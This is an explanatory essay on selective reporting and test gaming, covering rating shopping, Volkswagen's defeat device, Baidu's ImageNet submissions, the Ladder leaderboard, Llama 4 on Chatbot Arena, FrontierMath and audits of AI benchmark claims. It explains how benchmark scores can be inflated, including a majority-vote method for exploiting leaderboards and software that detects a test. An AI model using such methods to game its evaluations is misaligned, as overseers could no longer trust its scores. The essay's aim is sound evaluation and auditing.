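Suppose 70% of a deal deserves an AAA rating, and the agencies' estimates of this share vary independently around the truth in a bell curve. For a simple deal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher of two estimates averages 71.1% and the highest of three averages 71.7%. For a complex deal with a standard deviation of 8 points, the averages are 74.5% and 76.8%. More competition between agencies therefore makes the published ratings less accurate, even though no agency has lowered its standards.

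Investors can correct for rating shopping if they know how many agencies the issuer approached. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites a theoretical paper showing that shopping would be harmless if issuers had to disclose every rating they asked for, as the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 proposed. Such disclosure would create a complete record of requested ratings, much as a trial register does for trials.

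### When the agencies adjust to the client

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang asked whether shopping explained the inflated ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The alternative explanation is catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to win or keep the issuer's business. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into slices. The AAA slice gets paid first, so it is supposed to be very safe.

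If issuers shop among honest agencies, CDOs with two AAA ratings should be safer on average than those with only one, because some issuers with one rating may have failed to get a second. If agencies instead cater to issuers, a second AAA rating adds little information.

Investors before the crisis seem to have suspected that issuers shopped for ratings. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA slices when only one of the two main agencies, Moody's and S&P, had rated the deal. They treated the missing rating as bad news, as disclosure theory says a sceptical buyer should.

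In this case they were wrong. The odds of an event of default, such as a missed interest payment, were about 0.28 times as high for a CDO with one of the two ratings as for a CDO with both. The study controlled for year of issue and asset type, but only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Few deals had only one rating, and some 85% of the AAA capital rated by either agency was rated by both. Where both rated the capital and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed for 96% of it. To see how the agencies reached such agreement, Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions behind 716 CDOs that both had rated. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation differed by 57%. With such different assumptions, their models should often have supported AAA slices of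 different sizes.

The agencies closed the gap by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10 points larger than S&P's did, S&P granted about 7 points more than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 points. Larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades later, which is evidence against the idea that the agencies made them because they knew something useful that their models left out.

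This evidence isn't conclusive. If agencies were catering, they should also respond more strongly to a more generous rival than to a stricter one. The estimates differed in that direction, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level for either agency once the researchers controlled for risk. They acknowledge that S&P may have had legitimate information that happened to bring its ratings closer to Moody's, or that banks may have designed deals around Moody's model.

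Earlier research had supported the idea that issuers shopped for ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that slices with one rating were more likely to be downgraded, although more than 80% had two or three. Its data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, and covered the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves. For ordinary corporate bonds, Griffin and colleagues cite one study that found signs of shopping near the border of investment grade and another that found none.

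Shopping and catering also overlap, because an agency is under pressure to cater only if the issuer can go elsewhere. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one questionable deal. The banker on that deal found another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

A rule that forces issuers to list every agency they approached can expose shopping, which leaves an unpublished rating behind. Catering leaves no omitted rating to find, because the agency has already turned its unfavourable judgement into a favourable one. Griffin and colleagues could detect catering only because the agencies published their methods and many of their assumptions, which let the researchers calculate what an unadjusted rating would have been.

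### Volkswagen on the road

Even a company that doesn't choose its tester may know the test conditions in advance. Regulators certify a car's emissions from laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed driving pattern. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads in the United States. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who were on the research team, report an award of about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget they had proposed.

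*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of a BMW X5, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, using portable equipment that measured their exhaust as they drove. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the routes represented driving conditions in California's main population centres, and one car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The team also tested two of the three cars in the California regulator's laboratory, to compare the same car on the road and in the laboratory.

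WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW passed, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*. That made it harder to blame the equipment or the routes for the Volkswagens' results. Real driving is often more demanding than a laboratory test, which could have explained a modest excess, but emissions 15 times the limit are hard to explain that way.

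Three cars are a very small sample, and a faulty part could ruin the results for one of them. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) combined the American results with data from Europe, for a total of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. The road tests did not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much, and California's regulator took up that question (West Virginia University, 2019). In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test and fully turned on the emission controls only during that test.

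Volkswagen cheated on the test itself, which goes further than selective reporting. It did not need to withhold bad laboratory results, because the software produced good ones. Even a complete record of its official tests would have shown no problem, and an independent laboratory repeating the same test would have got the same result.

The road tests worked because the researchers chose conditions that the software did not treat as a test. They also didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation, since anyone who can obtain a car can drive it on a public road. The back-checkers in Gujarat, who had to measure pollution inside private factories, had the regulator's backing.

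## Leaderboards, hidden test sets and repeated private testing, 2015 to 2025

Volkswagen could program its cars to pass the emissions test because it knew how the test was run. An AI developer has a similar advantage when a benchmark's questions and answers are public, since it can train its model on them. A held-out test removes this advantage by keeping the questions secret from the developer.

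In a weaker but common version, the host publishes the questions and keeps only the answers secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how this works in machine-learning competitions. The host gives every team a training set, for example photographs labeled with what they show, and a test set of unlabeled photographs. Each team uses its program to label the test photographs and sends the labels to the host. The host compares them with the correct labels and ranks the teams by their best scores on a public leaderboard.

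Every attempt goes through the host, so the host can log who submitted, when, and with what score. A team can't delete its bad results from this log. The log is a complete record of the team's attempts on that test, as long as the host knows which accounts belong to the team.

### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

The yearly ImageNet challenge asked programs to sort 100,000 photographs into 1,000 categories, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*. Each team could submit to the test server twice a week. In 2015, researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%. Customs Today reported error rates of 4.82% for Google and 4.9% for Microsoft.

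In June 2015 the organisers reported from their log that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). The limit allowed about 48 submissions in that time. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

The organisers said the extra submissions could help a team in two ways. It can test many slightly different programs and report the one that happened to score best. It can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, so that its later programs suit these particular photographs. The organisers told Baidu that its results weren't directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months.

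Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed him, but AIwire (2015) quotes him as saying that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

The log showed how often the team had submitted, which nobody could have learned from its paper. But the organisers noticed the irregularities only on 14 May, nearly six months after the first of these submissions, because the team had used 30 accounts that looked like separate teams.

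### The Ladder

Limiting submissions slows a team down, but the team can still learn a little about the hidden answers from each score and combine what it learns. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, some sets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The team reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sets. This final submission should score about 60% on the leaderboard, although the same method would score about 50% on new questions.

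Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions, splits the hidden answers into two parts. It uses one part to score entries on the public leaderboard during the contest and the other to determine the final ranking. The split protects the final ranking, but teams can still inflate their scores on the public leaderboard.

Three months before the Baidu case became public, Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a best error rate for each team and works as follows:

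1. A team submits its answers, and the host calculates their error rate.
2. If the error rate beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, publishes it and records it as the new best.
3. Otherwise the host repeats the previous best, and the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough.

With a margin of 1 percentage point, a first submission with an error rate of 20.3% appears as 20%. A second with 19.4% also appears as 20%, because it is not below 19%. A third with 18.6% appears as 19%. The team that submitted random answers would see its score change only once or twice in 1,000 attempts. It could no longer tell which sets of answers had scored slightly better by chance, so it would have almost nothing to combine.

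Blum and Hardt prove a limit on how far the leaderboard can stray from the true performance of the best submission. If *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test questions, the maximum error is roughly proportional to

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

When the host publishes every score, the error can grow with √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. The Ladder's error bound grows with the cube root of log *k*. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √*k* by 10, but the cube root of log *k* by only about 1.4. Replaying the submissions from a real Kaggle contest through the Ladder also produced a leaderboard very close to Kaggle's own, so the Ladder would have changed little for honest teams.

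The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A host facing a team with 30 accounts would therefore need roughly 30 times as much test data. Blum and Hardt also describe a more conservative version that avoids this problem by tracking each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team.

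The Ladder reduces how much a team gains from repeated attempts, but readers of the leaderboard still don't see how many attempts the team made or the scores that failed to beat the previous best.

### How much the best of N exaggerates

Best-of-N reporting inflates a score even if the developer learns nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose all *N* versions are equally good, and each score differs from the true value by an independent random error that follows a bell curve with standard error *s*.

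Write Φ(*x*) for the chance that one score is less than *x* standard errors above the true value. The chance that all *N* scores are below that point is Φ(*x*)^*N*. For *N* = 10, this reaches one half when Φ(*x*) is 0.933, which means that *x* is 1.50. The best of ten scores therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high. Its average is slightly higher because the best score is occasionally very lucky. In units of *s*, the average excess is

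∫ [Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*)^*N*] d*x*,

taken over all values of *x*. A computer gives these values:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess if *s* is 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 3.5 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 5.2 |
| 200 | 2.75*s* | 6.3 |

The last column is for a model with a true score of 84% on HumanEval. It counts only the variance from randomness in the model's answers, assuming this is two-thirds of the total, as in Miller's example.

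The table also gives a rough idea of how much luck could have helped Baidu. An error rate of 4.58% on 100,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If the 200 submissions had been equally good, with independent errors, the lowest measured error rate would have been about 0.18 points below the true rate on average. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. Similar programs make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck was probably smaller. This estimate leaves out whatever the team gained by using the scores to decide what to try next.

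The versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the best score also tends to select a better version. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test has a standard error of 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the best score averages 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points above the typical version's. On average, 16/25 of that lead is real, so the chosen version is about 4.9 points better than the typical one and its published score is about 2.8 points too high.

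Testing several versions has helped the developer find a better product, but it has also inflated that product's score. A rival that has equally good versions but tests only one will score 7.7 points lower on average.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, users write the questions, so there is no fixed set. Two anonymous models answer each question, and the user votes for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. A language model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or 64% for a lead of 100 points.

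New questions arrive all the time, so a developer can't simply train its model on the test. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question users put to the model. Questions also recur, and 7.3% of those in one sample from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that included Maverick. A version of Maverick had done very well on Chatbot Arena, but it differed from the model that the public could download. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that the version on Chatbot Arena was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation.

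LMArena, the leaderboard's operator (now called Arena), published over 2,000 of the contests. It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

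heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". The high score was also real, as far as anyone knows, but it belonged to a model that the public couldn't download.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many other models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The operator had removed contests involving private models from its published data, so the researchers collected their own.

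From January to March 2025, their software entered about 150 contests a day and sent the anonymous models the question "Who are you?" Many responses were similar to "Llama, trained by Meta." Chatbot Arena discards votes when a response reveals the model's identity, so the contests did not affect the rankings. As a further precaution, the software also sent an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

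After 5,864 contests, Singh and colleagues had attributed 64 private models to ten organisations, leaving another 14 unidentified. Meta had 27 of the private models, Google ten and Amazon seven. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 private versions then released a model that ranked second, but it does not name the developer.

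A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave answers identifying themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers attributed two of the 27 models to Meta from a single answer each. But 14 of the 27 gave more than 20 answers each that named Meta, so the total is probably not badly wrong. The count for other developers may be too low, because the three months fell just before a major release by Meta.

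Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had many results it did not publish. They couldn't see the private models' scores, so they did not show that the unpublished scores were worse or that Meta used them to choose which model to release.

Researchers used simulations to estimate how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score. The standard error of a Chatbot Arena score is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best score among 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each would therefore be about 13 points too high. A model with a true lead of 13 points wins only about 52% of contests against its rival, but the top models are often close enough for 13 points to change their order.

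In the simulation, the versions also differed in quality, and testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. A developer whose models were worse on average could overtake a rival by testing several and publishing the best, if the rival submitted only one.

Most of this increase may be a real improvement, although Singh and colleagues treat all of it as bias. In one of their examples, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions then scores about 42 points above the average version. About 38 of those points reflect Chatbot Arena users' real preference for that version, and only about 4 are luck.

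Users' preferences may not be a good guide to a model's other abilities. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the version with the most data won 49.9% of comparisons with a Meta model, while the version with none won 23.5%. But the version with the most data scored slightly lower on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. Private testing also supplies Arena data, because each extra version on the site receives more questions from users.

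The researchers tested their argument on the real leaderboard too. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere, without telling the operator that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models fell between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

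The 17-point difference between the identical copies is unremarkable. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the difference is about 1.1 times its standard error. It still supports Singh and colleagues' point, because a developer that published the higher score would have moved up four places by luck. The 38-point difference between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests that one really was better on Chatbot Arena.

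The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that the study began after the authors noticed the site showed users Cohere's model less often than rival models. The evidence for the 27 private models doesn't depend on trusting Cohere's motives, since the paper lists each model's name and sample answers.

### The operator's reply and the new rules

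Arena rejected the claim that it had secretly favoured large developers. It said it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as companies like OpenAI and xAI. Singh and colleagues counted 43 for Meta.

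Arena also objected to a simulation in the original paper in which private testing raised scores by more than 100 points, because this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. The revised paper puts the increase at 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary box still lists 100 points for ten.

Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. For 50 equally good versions, the table above gives about 14 points, and an approximation that Singh and colleagues use gives nearly 18. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effect of luck but disagree about whether finding a better version counts as distortion. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

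Testing several versions can improve the product, as Arena says, but a developer could do this just as well if the site published all the scores. Arena also pointed out that the effect of luck fades as new users vote on the released model. If luck inflated a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, pooling them with 3,000 new ones halves the inflation. The new votes correct the published score, but the scores of the other versions remain secret.

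Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test, for instance to three at a time. The operator adopted neither proposal. LMArena's September 2025 policy explicitly allows every developer to test multiple versions privately. Under the policy, LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. LMArena also promises to publish a list of retired models.

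The April 2026 edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

Under the current edition of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. If it doesn't, Arena gives it the result privately and removes the model from the site. The policy doesn't require Arena or the developer to reveal how many private versions there were.

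### FrontierMath and the o3 score

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December OpenAI said that its unreleased model o3 had solved over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for the next-best model.

Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

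FrontierMath was a held-out test for other developers but mostly not for OpenAI. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a statement from Epoch that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the 50 held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

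The held-out problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves 25% of the problems, its score on the 50 held-out problems has a standard error of about 6 points. That score would have to be about 13 points lower than its score on the other 250 for the difference to be statistically significant.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it independently and got a score of about 10%, less than half the figure OpenAI had announced. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's results to 18 April.

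Luck can't plausibly explain the difference. OpenAI's test used 180 problems and Epoch's used 290, so the standard errors were about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The 15-point gap is about four times its standard error. Even the best of 27 equally good versions would have scored only 6 or 7 points too high on OpenAI's test.

*Nobody's Perfect* quotes several other explanations that Epoch suggested. OpenAI might have given the model better supporting software or more computing power per problem, and the two tests used different sets of problems. If the larger set included the smaller one, the change of problems could explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the smaller set of 180 means 45 problems solved, and solving those 45 alone would have given a score of about 16% on the larger set.

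OpenAI had said in December that the score came from a setting with a lot of computing power. The released model was also different. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised it for speed, cost and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Most of the attention went to the higher score. Emphasising the best result is a mild form of selective reporting when the other result is public. It is not known whether OpenAI tried other settings or how they scored.

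Like other re-runs of published benchmarks, Epoch's test measured the publicly available model but could not reveal OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI had the problems and most of the solutions, so it could run the test as often as it liked without those runs appearing in Epoch's records.

OpenAI would have needed Epoch to grade its answers to the 50 held-out problems, so Epoch could have counted the attempts. Arena already has such a count and the private models' scores, but it shares them only with the developers. Hiding a test's questions makes it harder to train for the test, but a developer can still hide its scores unless the host publishes a log of every attempt.

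## Finding the gaps in AI developers' reports, 2025 and 2026

Arena doesn't publish its log of private attempts, and no host can log the tests that an AI developer runs on its own computers, so outsiders who want to know what a developer left out must start from what it published. They collect the results of many models in one table and look for missing entries. This takes time, but it needs no special access or cooperation from the developer.

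### Building the table

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a table of models and tests, and enter every published score with its source, date and test conditions.
2. For each blank, check whether the developer reported the test for its previous model, and whether rivals reported it at around the same time.
3. For each score, check whether the developer changed the test conditions.
4. Run the missing or altered tests independently, under the same conditions for every model.

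Suppose a company with three main rivals releases a new model:

| Test | Company's previous model | Rivals that reported the test | Company's new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62% | 3 of 3 | 71% |
| Coding | 55% | 3 of 3 | no score |
| Law | no score | 0 of 3 | no score |
| Laboratory work | 40%, one attempt per question | 2 of 3, one attempt | 58%, five attempts per question |

The missing coding score deserves attention first. The company ran this test on its previous model, and customers will want to compare the new result with rivals' scores. The missing law score means little, because nobody reports that test.

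The new model's laboratory score is 18 points higher than the old one's, but the new model passes a question if any of its five attempts succeeds. A model with a 16% chance of success per attempt would score 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, if the attempts were independent and the questions equally hard. The new model could therefore be much worse than the old one.

A developer can have a good reason to drop a test. Its models may already score close to 100%, or somebody may have found errors in the questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. Yet *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions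 in 2025 release announcements came after FutureHouse's review. An investigator should therefore check whether a company that cites errors in one test still reports others with similar problems.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, show how to collect the scores. They started with a few recent models and read the developers' announcements, system cards and technical reports. These documents usually list scores for competitors' models too, so they added those models to the table and read the documents for them, continuing until no new models turned up. They then filled some of the gaps with scores from six public leaderboards.

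The result covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few scores, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Even then, only 23.3% of the pairs had a score, and about half of those scores came from someone other than the model's developer.

### Why most blanks prove little

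In Dye's model, silence suggests a bad result only if most companies have a result to report, and for most AI benchmarks they probably don't. Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. The other ten developers didn't mention that benchmark, and there is no reason to think that all ten ran it and disliked the result.

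Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models. Rivals may not have access to these benchmarks or may not want to promote them.

Missing scores are more informative for the few popular benchmarks. AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. But the competition took place in February 2025, so developers that released a model that January couldn't have used it. An investigator has to check which tests were available when each model was released before comparing a company with its rivals.

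The survey also deliberately excluded system cards, so a blank in its data may only mean that the developer published the score elsewhere. This is especially important for safety, because developers usually discuss bias, potential harms and safety in system cards. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark on these subjects in any of the announcements, so someone who read only the announcements might wrongly conclude that nobody had published a safety test.

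SemiAnalysis's survey of Chinese developers found safety results for 31 of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm counted only specific results for a named model, such as its resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and excluded general claims that a company had tested it. Only nine of the 31 models had results available at or before launch, so anyone deciding whether to adopt one of the other 22 on its first day had no published safety results to use.

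The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its survey doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. Leading American companies have, however, published safety reports for some of their major models.

A missing result is much stronger evidence of selective reporting if something else shows that the company ran the test. Someone close to the company may have said so, as xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks did about Grok 4. Many leading AI companies have also committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous capabilities. If a company promised to run a particular test before every release but published no result, then unless its policy allowed an exception, it either broke its promise or withheld the result, though a reader can't tell which.

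### Missing details and changed conditions

Developers can also leave out how they ran a test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

The standard has 28 criteria, several of which make selective reporting harder. A developer should identify the exact version of the model, state how many times it ran the test, and give a representative score such as the mean. It should also report results under alternative conditions, and say what result would have disproved its conclusion and whether it had preregistered this. A developer that follows these rules can't easily present the best of ten runs as an ordinary score. But none of the criteria requires a list of every test the developer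 ran, so a system card could satisfy all of them and still omit an entire test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two researchers assessed most of the tests separately, then settled disagreements with a third and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three researchers had worked on the standard.

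Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No card met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would disprove the company's conclusion. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's card never met more than 5 of 19. The researchers chose companies that already disclosed a lot, so the typical system card was probably less complete than these.

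Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not how good it was. The researchers filled this gap without running any tests themselves, by comparing Gemini's scores with published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test the experts had answered a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.

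Changing a test's conditions can change how models compare. OpenAI reported in its card that o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

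On the easier version, o3 looked no more capable in virology than its predecessor, possibly because that version was too easy to reveal the difference. The re-run found an important difference, but it did not show that OpenAI had tried to hide it. OpenAI's card stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out.

Most published scores lack even the details needed for such a check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from public sources. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing in 93.9% of cases. In 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported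 results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

The researchers' format also has a field for a link to a preregistration, which was empty for every benchmark. Readers of these results almost never have an advance plan to compare them with, though some AI tests may be preregistered in sources the survey didn't collect.

In the survey, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold, though the survey gives a share of only 7.2% among all pairs with more than one reporter. If the threshold is 5 percentage points and each score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, two scores would differ by that much by chance about 16% of the time. Chance alone can't explain 94 out of 181, but different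 test settings might, and missing details make this hard to check.

The model itself can change from one benchmark to the next. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, every published score could be accurate even though no single model achieved them all. A table with one row labelled "Llama 4 Maverick" would hide this, so each score needs the exact model version next to it.

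### Epoch's re-runs of GPQA Diamond

The last step is to run the tests independently. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared the developer's reported score with its own. It then divided the difference by the standard error of its own measurement to get a z-score.

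| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

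None of the z-scores came close to the significance threshold of 1.96, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The result is good evidence against large exaggerations, because the test would almost certainly have detected it if a developer had added 10 points to its score.

The test is much less likely to detect small exaggerations. With a standard error of 2.5 points, an inflation of 3 points is 1.2 standard errors. The measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so random error must add at least another 0.76. That happens about 22% of the time, so the test would miss the inflation in nearly four cases out of five.

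Best-of-N reporting would typically inflate a score by about this much. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. If the scores from separate runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Epoch's test would detect an inflation of that size only about 15% of the time.

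Combining the eight comparisons makes the test more sensitive to a habit shared by all the developers. The z-scores add up to 2.03, and dividing by √8 gives a combined score of about 0.7, which is far from significant. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that figure, which isn't really self-reported, the combined score rises to about 1.1, which chance could still easily produce.

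The seven remaining developers' reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 3.1. The combined test would have had about an 86% chance of detecting inflation if all seven had added 3 points, but only about a 7% chance if one had, because the six uninflated scores would dilute the evidence. The data are therefore evidence against widespread inflation of 3 points but provide little evidence about any particular company.

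Epoch treats its own score as correct, and acknowledges that a consistent bias in its method would go unnoticed. If models scored lower with Epoch's software than with the developers' software, honest developers would appear to exaggerate. A bias in the other direction would hide real exaggeration.

The choice of benchmark also limits what the re-runs can show. GPQA Diamond was the second most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' survey, and the most popular among Western developers. Leaving it out would be a poor way to hide a weakness, because the omission would attract attention. Results may differ on less prominent tests. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outsiders have measured lower scores than developers reported on some benchmarks, and Epoch itself found a lower score when it tested o3 on FrontierMath.

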